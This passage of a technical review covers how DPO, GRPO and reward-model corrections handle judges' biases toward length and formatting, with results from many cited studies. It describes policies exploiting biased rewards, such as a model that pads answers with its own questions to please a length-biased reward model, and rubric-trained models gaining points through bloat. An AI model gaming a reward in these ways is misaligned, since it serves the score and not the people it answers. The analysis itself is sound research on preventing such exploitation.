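Length-normalized DPO has become a common default in open models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used it for eight models on the recommendation of the Tülu 3 team, though the paper also describes DPO as inherently length-normalized, which is not true of the standard loss. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, uses it with $\beta = 5$, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same loss and value for the earlier OLMo 2. *Limite 1B*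 (November 2026), a report on a small model, also uses length-normalized DPO with $\beta = 5$.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 647 preference pairs, 447 of them about style. Its reason for normalizing by length is that a model trained with the standard loss could have satisfied those 447 pairs by length alone.

These projects train on a fixed set of pairs, where normalization seems to limit length. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes the answers as more concise and the training as more stable. In the Arena-Hard comparison above, SimPO gave shorter answers than DPO for both starting models (796 tokens against 921, and 505 against 533) and had higher win rates.

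A loss that controls length in one round of training may not do so over several. In *AIPO*, Shen and colleagues compared losses for iterative training, tuning the settings of each, and found that SimPO, which normalizes for length, improved quickly but produced much longer answers than the others. They conclude that normalization alone is unsuitable for training on a model's own answers. They tested SimPO on only one 12-billion-parameter model, and it lacks the reference model that length-normalized DPO keeps, so the result may not carry over to the loss that the open models use.

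Length normalization may not hold length steady, because it removes an advantage that long answers have in the reward calculation but doesn't change which answers the judge prefers. If the judge keeps choosing longer answers, the policy can still learn to write them. SimPO may have a further weakness because repetitive text is easy to predict, so padding can raise an answer's average log-probability.

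Length normalization also doesn't control formatting. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied preference pairs whose chosen and rejected answers came from two models of different strength. Training on answers from one pair of OLMo 2 models gave poor results, even though the loss was length-normalized and the answers hardly differed in length. A policy can learn to tell chosen from rejected answers by features such as bold text and hash signs. A simple classifier given only such features did so on the mathematics answers of two model pairs, scoring 83% and 100%, where 50% is chance.

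### Using the reference model's opinion

Shen and colleagues' own loss starts from the observation that a model's answers to one prompt resemble each other, which makes the judge's ranking less reliable. They ask whether the reference model agrees with the judge. Let $s_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference. DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(s_\theta - s_{\text{ref}}))$, and AIPO changes it to

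$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)s_{\text{ref}})\big) - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

At the start of a round, the policy equals the reference, and the preference term gives a pair the weight $\sigma(\alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}})$. Long answers usually have lower log-probabilities, so $s_{\text{ref}}$ tends to be negative when the chosen answer is longer, which lowers the pair's weight. In Shen and colleagues' data, tokens the model wrote itself had an average log-probability of about −0.27. At that average and an illustrative $\alpha\beta$ of 0.02, a pair would have a weight of about 0.37 if the chosen answer were 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and about 0.63 if it were 100 tokens shorter.

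This makes AIPO partly an implicit length penalty, and a milder one than Liu and colleagues' at these settings. The correlation between $s_{\text{ref}}$ and the length difference was only −0.47, and a long answer is not penalized if the reference model already assigns it a high probability.

The last term in the loss rewards the policy for making the chosen answer more likely in absolute terms. Without it, the modified preference loss reduced the probabilities of both answers. Adding such a term to ordinary DPO made little difference to performance, but adding it to the modified loss clearly improved results at a given length.

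AIPO kept length nearly steady with Llama 3 8B but not with Mistral 7B. With Llama 3 8B, its answers averaged 1,977 characters, 4% more than the starting model's, and its length-controlled win rate was 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO. With Mistral 7B, its answers averaged 2,423 characters, 45% more than the starting model's. They were also longer than SPPO's, which averaged 2,163, while the length-controlled win rate was only one point higher than SPPO's. Shen and colleagues tuned their settings on a different model and reused them here, which may explain part of the difference.

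### Staying close to the original model

Tang and colleagues modified the SPPO loss to penalize moving away from the original model, which should limit drift if a moving reference lets it accumulate. The penalty made answers longer when it used reverse KL to measure distance and shorter when it used forward KL.

Forward KL penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to answers that the original model is likely to give. Tang and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to the penalty's tendency to spread the policy over all of the original model's answers, but strengthening the penalty also reduced the win rate.

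Their best Mistral model combined forward KL, weighted at 0.1, with reverse KL, weighted at 0.5. Its answers averaged 1,763, 1,992 and 2,286 characters over three rounds, starting shorter than SPPO's and ending longer. Its length-controlled win rate was 35.4%, against 28.5% for SPPO. The anchor evidently improved the answers but didn't hold their length steady.

Changing the reference model has a similar record. Fu and Xue found that using the average of all earlier policies as the next reference raised the length-controlled win rate after three rounds from 23.4% to 31.6%, and that learned weights raised it to 38.8%. These win rates alone don't show whether responses grew longer. A more drastic option is to restart each round from the original model and keep only the new training pairs. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tested this in DPO experiments with two personas, one lucky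 and one misanthropic, and found that the traits grew when training continued from the latest model and stopped growing when it restarted. Whether restarting would also stop growth in length is an open question, because a length preference may not spread the way a persona does.

### When the judge prefers short answers

The methods so far address growth in length, but preference data can also favor shorter responses. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, ran into this problem while trying to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model write Chinese that sounds less like AI. The prompts asked for essays of about 300 characters. A language model compared each pair of essays twice, with the order swapped, and Qian kept the pairs on which both verdicts agreed. The chosen essay was shorter in 68% of these pairs, even though the two essays never differed by more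 than 100 characters.

Qian retrained the model several times, always from the same starting point, so the rows below are separate experiments and not successive rounds.

| Training | Median length (characters) | Win rate against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 237 | – |
| DPO, 89 pairs | 151 | 83.3 |
| DPO, 240 pairs | 75 | not tested |
| DPO, 90 pairs within 30 characters of each other | 121 | not tested |
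| DPO, 240 pairs, supervised term with weight 0.3 | 173 | not tested |
| DPO, 240 pairs, supervised term with weight 0.1 | 156 | 77.1 |

With 240 pairs, length collapsed to a quarter of what the prompt asked for. Balancing the average length of chosen and rejected essays across the dataset didn't help. Keeping only pairs of nearly equal length didn't help either, and the median length still fell by half. Qian's explanation is that the judge favored a colloquial style and colloquial essays tend to be short, so the policy learned brevity along with the style. This is the same leakage that Moya and colleagues describe, but in the opposite direction. It is the clearest evidence here that equal lengths in the data do not guarantee stable length in the policy.

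Adding a supervised term, $-\frac{w}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the loss did help. It is much like the last term in AIPO. DPO can push a feature further than its examples do, as it did with Geng and colleagues' section headers. The supervised term pulls the policy toward the chosen answers themselves, which were of ordinary length here.

The repair only partly worked. With a weight of 0.3, the style improvements disappeared. With 0.1 they survived, but the median length was still a third below the starting model's. (Qian's text gives longer medians for the last three rows of the table, 170, 246 and 213, which make the repair look more complete. The table uses the figures measured under identical generation settings.) When a judge compared the models directly, the repaired one was also no better than the one trained on 89 pairs. The win rates come from only eight held-out prompts.

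A supervised term should also slow growth under a judge that prefers length, but it can't stop that growth over many rounds. In each round the chosen answers come from the latest policy, and a biased judge picks ones that are longer than average. In the earlier example with four answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the chosen answers would be about 124 characters longer than average, so the supervised term's target length would rise by roughly that amount each round.

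### Choosing a method

None of these experiments compares pairing rules, penalized scores and loss terms on the same model with the same judge, so they don't support a ranking. Closing the length gap in the pairs is the easiest first step, because the developer can check the result before training. A developer could also choose $\rho$ by measuring that gap, instead of training several models. If length still changes after a round trained on pairs with no gap, the cause is the loss or a trait correlated with length, and the developer could next try adding a length term or a supervised term to the loss.

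| Method | What it needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length filter on chosen answers | A maximum length | Prompts whose best answer is long | Leaves the bias in the remaining pairs |
| Tier rule | Several scored answers per prompt and a value of $\rho$ | A smaller quality difference within each pair | The right $\rho$ changes between runs and rounds |
| Length penalty on scores | Numerical scores and a search for $\alpha$ each round | Almost no computation | Too large an $\alpha$ picks bad short answers; length can still grow with no gap |
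| Length term in the loss | A coefficient $\alpha$, tuned by training | Extra training runs, and possibly accuracy on some tasks | A wrong $\alpha$ adds up over rounds |
| Learned bias term | An attribute to correct for, ideally with annotator identities | A few extra parameters | Removed only about half of the lengthening; can't tell shared bias from real quality |
| Length-normalized loss | A new value of $\beta$ | Nothing extra per training step | Leaves the judge's bias in the pairs; SimPO's answers grew over rounds |
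| AIPO | The reference model's log-probabilities and two coefficients | Tuning for each model | Answers still grew by 45% on Mistral 7B |
| Penalty for leaving the original model | A copy of the original model and a choice of distance measure | Memory, computation and tuning | Reverse KL lengthened answers; forward KL lowered the win rate |
| Supervised term on chosen answers | A weight $w$ | Some of the style that the judge rewarded | Too large a $w$ cancels the training; the target moves if chosen answers keep growing |

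## Can judges and reward models be made indifferent to style?

Besides using pairing rules and loss terms to work around a biased judge, a developer can try to correct the judge itself, either while training a reward model or afterwards. The best corrections nearly eliminate a preference for bold text or lists on test pairs and reduce accuracy only slightly. Length bias is harder to correct, partly because the longer answer is sometimes better. Except for a plain length penalty, published tests of these corrections cover at most one round of DPO or a single run of online reinforcement learning.

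### Separating quality from length

An ordinary reward model has one linear layer, or head, that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two heads on the same representation, one for a quality score $r_Q$ and one for a length score $r_L$. During training, only their sum has to explain which answer people preferred:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w) + r_L(x,y_w) - r_Q(x,y_l) - r_L(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

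This loss leaves open how the two heads divide the work, so a second one pushes everything related to length into $r_L$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r_L, |y|).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and the answers' token counts within a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with length. A third term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. After training, the developer discards the length head and scores answers with $r_Q$ alone.

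ODIN is a reward model trained on 22,065 human comparisons, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna. The rank correlation between its scores and response length (Kendall's τ) was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

But the quality head was still far from indifferent to length. It identified the preferred answer 82.4% of the time when that answer was longer and 45.4% of the time when it was shorter, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary model. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so the quality head must have picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs and the ordinary model in about 78%.

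This is probably because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}$ is computed separately on the chosen and rejected answers in a batch, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. Scores can be uncorrelated with length across prompts and still be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. A near-zero correlation between score and length across a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to use in iterative DPO.

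ODIN did help in online training. When answers were of similar length, GPT-4 scored policies trained on the quality head higher than policies trained on the ordinary reward model, even when a length penalty was added to the ordinary reward. This held for two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. Eight students who compared answers from models of similar average length also preferred those from the ODIN-trained models.

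### Extending the method to bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues replaced length in the correlation loss with the number of bold words or list items. Fewer than 2% of the answers in their data contained bold text, and in a batch without any, all the counts are zero and the correlation is meaningless. They therefore grouped pairs by whether the format appeared in them and skipped the correlation loss for batches without it.

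The first two columns of the table give the percentage of controlled pairs in which the reward model picked the formatted version. The remaining columns give its accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench, after the researchers removed pairs in which only one answer had the format.

| Training | Bold | Lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
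| Bold corrected, no batches skipped | 56.0 | – | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Bold corrected, batches skipped | 54.5 | – | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Bold and lists corrected, batches skipped | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| All pairs with either format deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

With the skipping rule, correcting both formats lowered accuracy by at most about one point on any part of the benchmark. Deleting the formatted pairs removed the preference just as well, but discarded 57% of the training data and left a noticeably weaker reward model.

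Zhang and colleagues write that they used only the pattern head as the reward, which must be a slip. The correlation loss trains that head to give higher scores to responses with more bold words or list items, so it would favour formatting even more than an uncorrected model. ODIN discards the equivalent head, and the near-even preferences in the table only make sense if Zhang and colleagues discarded theirs too.

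A judge that picks lists close to 50% of the time may still be too biased for repeated training. In the ideal version of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model updated each round, a judge that picks the list in 53% of pairs would multiply the odds that the model writes a list by about 37 over three rounds. Measuring the judge's preference on 200 test pairs also leaves a margin of error of about 7 points. Narrowing that to 2 points would take about 2,400 pairs, which is practical with a reward model.

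Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO with a reward model they had deliberately biased. They did not train a policy with the corrected reward model.

### Corrections that create other problems

Correcting some of a reward model's biases can also change its preferences for traits the correction didn't target. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce biases other than formatting. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled pairs, its preference for bold text was weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists was stronger, at 84% compared with 68.5%. FsfairX's mild preference for affirmative openings became a clear preference against them in OffsetBias.

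A correction can also remove too much. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on human comparisons of answers to questions, using ODIN's method and length balancing, which evens out length differences in the training data. They report each model's error rate separately for pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. They then trained a policy on each reward model with PPO.

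| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Errors, longer answer preferred (%) | Errors, shorter answer preferred (%) | Policy's average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 19.5 | 64.2 | 261 |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 206 |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 63.2 | 30.5 | 46.6 | 228 |

Length balancing made answers much shorter than the 198 tokens the policy averaged before PPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting policy beat the policy trained on the ordinary reward model on 25% of prompts and lost on 45%. On prompts that Bu and colleagues classify as needing long answers, it won 20% and lost 56%.

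They appear to group prompts by whether the preferred answer was the longer one. Any model that stops using length as a shortcut will do worse on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer, so some of the extra errors are unavoidable. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence that the corrections also removed useful information.

Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length head and adds a third head, which reads only the prompt and predicts a weight $w(x)$ for how much length should count. The final reward is $r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r_L(x,y)$. The policy trained on this reward won 37% of comparisons with the one trained on the ordinary reward and lost 28%.

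This method could be risky over many rounds. On a prompt with a positive weight, the length head keeps adding reward as answers grow, because training encourages its output to rise with length. The formula doesn't specify a sufficient length for that prompt.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Other methods adjust the scores of an existing reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a curve of score against length over a large set of answers, then subtracts the curve from the scores. This takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor. The same approach works for Markdown features and for GPT-4 as a pairwise judge. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to learn the curve, and reports a smaller length gap between chosen and rejected answers than with earlier methods.

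Fein and colleagues edit the representation from which the reward model computes its score. To find the direction associated with length, they average the representations of long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers, and scale the result to a unit vector $p$. They then remove that direction from the representation $h$ of every new answer:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

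Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component along $p$, so it no longer affects the score. Across five reward models, this lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing a direction for hedged wording left it at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. The average size of the correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval prompts and from 0.076 to 0.007 on school mathematics. For AlpacaEval, they built new probes from other AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the mathematics ones.

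The method does not always work. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence, the correlation between one model's preferred confidence label and whether it had identified the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In another model, the same correction at full strength reduced that correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because it removed useful information. They also found no direction whose removal would stop reward models from agreeing with users' mistakes without making them less likely to agree when users were right.

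CIRM, a method from Shinoda and colleagues, identifies neurons whose activity rises or falls with any of five traits: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It then holds these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median activity for every answer.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They wrote 500 answers in Markdown and plain text, and picked the ten features whose activity rose most strongly and consistently with Markdown. Their method sets those features to zero when the reward model scores an answer. The features most closely tied to formatting were mainly in the first few layers, and one responded to the asterisks that mark bold text.

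### Reweighting the training data

Wang and colleagues change how much each training pair counts, then train the reward model again. They start with an ordinary reward model and sample many slightly altered versions of its parameters. If versions that do worse on a training pair also tend to do worse on some test, giving that pair more weight should improve the test result. The susceptibility of a test loss $\phi$ to pair $j$ expresses this as a covariance over the altered versions:

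$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big],$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$ and $L$ is the average training loss. The researchers then choose how they want the test losses to change and solve for the smallest changes in weight that should achieve it.

Wang and colleagues used the three parts of RM-Bench as their tests. The benchmark has concise, detailed, and detailed Markdown versions of every answer. The better answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in Hard ones. The researchers aimed for a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower one on Hard comparisons. About 5% of the 74,508 training pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

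### How much bias the corrections remove

A reward model indifferent to style should be equally accurate on all three parts of RM-Bench. The table shows accuracy before and after each correction. The SteerRM row averages six reward models. Shinoda and colleagues tested CIRM alongside post-hoc calibration and the length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character.

| Correction | Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Easy minus Hard (points) |
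|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM | FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 39 → 40 |
| CIRM | GRM, 2B | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 | 41 → 39 |
| Length penalty | FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4 | 75.7 → 77.1 | 49.8 → 59.6 | 39 → 23 |
| Post-hoc calibration | FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 39 → −20 |
| SteerRM | Six Llama-based models | 88.1 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 73.1 | 46.2 → 53.5 | 42 → 30 |
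| Reweighted data | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 45 → 17 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids the trade-off between easy and hard cases, but on this benchmark it does so mostly by changing very little. Some of the original Easy accuracy came from rewarding style, so a fall in it is not in itself a fault. Normal accuracy is a better measure of the harm a correction does, and no correction reduced it by more than 1.6 points.

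Post-hoc calibration overcorrected FsfairX, which then favoured plainer answers. SteerRM removed about 30% of the gap, but it targets only Markdown, while RM-Bench also varies length. Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method that subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the model's internal activity. This reversed the bias in one model, cutting Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8% and raising Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%.

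The features found in one reward model also do not transfer well to another. When Sun and colleagues tried this, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal.

Reweighting removed the most bias without reversing it, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 77.4% to 76.0%. But the researchers used RM-Bench to compute the weights, so the RM-Bench results partly reflect tuning to that benchmark. The average also combines different effects across prompt types. On chat prompts, Easy and Hard accuracy became almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%, while on programming prompts they stayed near 73% and 29%.

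The correction also lowered accuracy on harmless prompts that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, from 92.2% to 75.4% even when the answers being compared matched in style. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the longer answer was rightly preferred. A second version, which set separate targets for each type of prompt, raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3.

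Shinoda and colleagues also tested their corrections in one round of DPO. The chat version of Llama 3 8B generated five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and FsfairX ranked the answers.

| Judge | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,968 | 32.1 | 26.1 |
| FsfairX | 2,368 | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 2,345 | 51.2 | 39.5 |
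| FsfairX with length penalty | 1,881 | 46.9 | 44.0 |
| FsfairX with post-hoc calibration | 1,929 | 47.1 | 43.1 |

Answers grew by 20% with the uncorrected judge and by 19% with CIRM. The plain length penalty stopped the growth and gave the highest length-controlled win rate. On this evidence, a developer mainly concerned with length has little reason to use a more elaborate correction. But a length penalty does not correct a preference for bold text when answers are the same length, so formatting still needs its own correction.

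### Prompted judges and rubrics

A developer can tell a prompted language model to ignore length and formatting, but such general instructions are unreliable. Yuan and colleagues included one in their grading prompt, and their model's answers still kept getting longer, although they had no run without it for comparison. Naming a specific habit can work better, but the developer has to know about the habit already. In *OPD Before RL*, a model's score fell by half when the researchers told the grader to ignore claims such as "this answer is complete".

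Rubrics can favour longer answers because of the criteria they contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria from rubrics for 500 prompts. They found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to checks for errors or unwanted content. In HealthBench, a set of medical rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated.

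They used such rubrics and a fairly accurate grader to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with GRPO. The share of content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria it met about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At these weights, the first change adds about 13 points to a score out of 100 and the second subtracts about 0.2. Even if the model had failed every criterion about errors and unwanted content, it would have lost only about 4 points.

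GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the model's answers before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Language models often favour longer answers, which makes their preference for the original more convincing. The link between the rubrics' composition and the decline is only a correlation, because the study did not include a model trained on rebalanced rubrics.

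A more accurate grader is less likely to credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, but it still rewards extra content if the criteria ask for it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The grading prompt in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) asks the judge to raise the rubric weight of each criterion about what to avoid, so that an answer loses at least as many points by breaking the criterion as it could gain by adding content. A criterion against false statements can end up with several times the highest weight in the original rubric. This works only if the rubric contains such criteria.

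Another option is to rewrite all answers in a common style before the judge sees them. A short program can strip out Markdown so that the judge can't reward bold text directly, but this can make tables and code harder to read, so some prompts need an exception. Length is harder to standardize because a language model that condenses an answer may drop useful details or fix mistakes. RM-Bench was built using rewritten answers, but whether rewriting slows drift over several rounds of training is an open question. Even if the judge never sees the formatting, the policy trains on the original answers, so it can still learn any format that is more common among the winners.

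### Checking the judge again each round

Of these corrections, only the plain length penalty has been tested over successive rounds of DPO. Chen and colleagues ran it for two rounds and re-estimated its strength each time. ODIN and Bu and colleagues' method have been used to guide online training, where the policy's answers also change as it learns. CIRM and post-hoc calibration have been tested in DPO on a policy's own answers, and Fein and colleagues' probes have been tested by picking the best of 64 answers. The evidence for SteerRM, reweighting, and Zhang and colleagues' two heads comes from fixed test sets.

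Fixed test sets can miss problems that appear during training. A developer may correct a reward model on data with few bolded answers, then use it to rank answers from a policy that uses bold in a quarter of them. A correction can also shift optimization pressure to another trait, and *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish this shift from a successful correction.

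Before building each round's training pairs, the developer can repeat the checks on the latest policy's own answers. To check formatting, the developer can strip the Markdown from a sample of answers and count how often the judge prefers the original. To check length, they can measure the correlation between score and length within each prompt and average the results. They can also use the sample to test for a preference for confident wording or agreement with the user, since correcting one preference may strengthen another. If a preference has returned, the developer can use these answers to build new probes or refit the length curve.

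These checks only cover traits that someone has thought to measure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a way to look for others during training. A language model reads groups of recent answers, labelled as higher- or lower-scored, and lists serious flaws that appear only in the higher-scored ones. Each flaw becomes an added penalty. To guard against penalizing real quality, the prompt has the model leave out neutral style and return an empty list if it finds no such flaws. But a harmless-looking habit, such as a few more bullet points each round, may then go unreported until it is common.

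## What do length penalties do in online reinforcement learning, and where does the pressure go?

GRPO compares answers within a group at every training step, so a judge's length bias enters every update. Most versions subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. If reward and length have a correlation of 0.2 within a group, an answer one standard deviation longer than average has an expected advantage of about 0.2, so training makes it more likely and the next step samples from a slightly wordier policy. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse when the answers are almost equally good, because it magnifies small differences in reward, including those due to length.

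### One company's attempts to stop the growth

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, describe how the company T-Tech encountered this while training a model for more than 200 internal applications. They tested their methods on Qwen3 8B. The table gives scores and average lengths in tokens on two chat benchmarks, a Russian version of Arena-Hard and one built from the company's own traffic.

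| Training | Arena-Hard (Russian) | Length | In-house | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.9 | 1,388 | 54.8 | 308 |
| DPO | 85.1 | 2,064 | 57.4 | 384 |
| DPO, data rebalanced towards shorter chosen answers | 85.6 | 2,010 | 57.1 | 375 |
| GRPO with length penalty | 82.7 | 1,274 | 59.1 | 362 |
| GRPO with length penalty and stronger KL penalty | 86.0 | 1,220 | 58.3 | 320 |

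DPO lengthened answers by 49% on the Russian benchmark, and rebalancing the pairs barely helped. GRPO with only the reward model's score was worse. The model learned to add its own questions to an answer and then answer them, which the length-biased reward model scored highly.

The fix had two parts. The first was a penalty that compares an answer's length $L$ with $L_0$, the length that a much larger Qwen3 model uses for the same prompt:

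$$R' = R\,\big(1 - \operatorname{sgn}(R)\,p\big), \qquad p = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{(L/L_0 - 1) - 0.1}{0.3 - 0.1},\; 0,\; 1\right).$$

An answer up to 10% longer than the baseline keeps its full reward. At 20% over, a reward of 2 becomes 1 and a reward of −2 becomes −3. Without the sign term, the −2 would become −1, so a bad answer would gain from being long. (The printed formula has $L/L_0$ without subtracting 1, which would cancel the positive reward of any answer longer than 30% of the baseline. The paper describes 0.1 and 0.3 as limits on the deviation in length, so the subtraction is almost certainly intended.)

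The second part was to raise the KL coefficient $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01. With the length penalty alone, the reward kept rising during training but the benchmark scores stagnated. With both, answers were 41% shorter than with DPO and scored about as well. No run used only the stronger KL penalty, so the table can't show how much that change alone would have shortened answers.

Two further results from T-Tech show how strongly the reward affects length. When the researchers added in-house preference pairs to the reward model's training data, a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to company prompts averaged 362 tokens instead of 286, and scored lower. When they trained a model to follow instructions using only programs that check whether an answer meets the stated constraints, length collapsed. Asked for an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE" that also answered a question about allergies, the model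 wrote only the seven letters. Tsymboi and colleagues fixed this by penalizing answers that passed the check but got a lower reward-model score than a stronger model's average. So a learned reward can be needed to keep answers from becoming too short, even though it also makes them too long.

### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token. Its weakness is that a policy can raise its reward by writing less, whether or not the answer is any good. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that additive penalties reduced task reward at every strength they tried, because shortening dominated the training. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

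$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell_i/\bar\ell}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.5, an answer of average length keeps 67% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 50%. The extra length lowers the final reward by 0.15 if the original reward was 0.9, but by only 0.05 if it was 0.3. Length therefore matters most among good answers, and an answer with no reward gains nothing by being short. Comparing lengths within a group also lets hard prompts have longer answers than easy ones.

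On mathematics, where a program checks the answers, GR³ produced shorter and more accurate answers than ordinary GRPO. After 800 training steps, GRPO solved 41.0% of the problems in a 2024 competition set with 12,885 tokens per answer, while GR³ solved 44.0% with 8,760. On an easier set, GR³ solved 88.7% against GRPO's 87.2%, with less than half the tokens. An earlier group-relative method shortened answers further on the easier set, but its accuracy there fell to 60.5%. In chat training with a reward model, Li and colleagues report that answers under GR³ grew at first and then shortened, while the reward rose as much as with GRPO.

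Their argument that multiplication removes the shortcut is too strong, though. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an answer of half the average length still scores higher than one of average length if its reward is up to 17% lower. When every answer in a group has the same positive reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels that reward, so GR³ and an additive penalty give each answer the same advantage for being short. The clear gain is in groups where every answer fails, because GR³ gives no signal there, while an additive penalty still favours shorter answers.

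### Length bonuses that leave the ranking's direction alone

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model with 31.6 billion parameters, introduced Group Relative Length Control (GRLC). GRLC adds two separately weighted terms to the quality reward. One adjusts each answer's reward by how its length compares with the rest of its group, and the other gives a bonus to concise answers that are good enough.

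*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem that GRLC and GR³ share. Both change the rewards before GRPO computes the advantages, so a length term for one answer also shifts the average that the other answers are compared with. Suppose an answer scores 0.01 above its group's average and receives no length bonus, while the bonuses in the group average 0.02. The answer is now 0.01 below the new average, and training makes it less likely even though the judge preferred it. When Weng and colleagues applied GR³ to stored groups of answers, it reversed the sign of 11.73% of the advantages with a reward model's graded scores, but only 0.30% when they converted those scores to pass or fail. Graded scores often differ very little within a group, so a small length term can reverse the sign of an advantage.

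Their own method, QGLAS, computes the advantage $A_i$ from quality alone and adds the length bonus afterwards:

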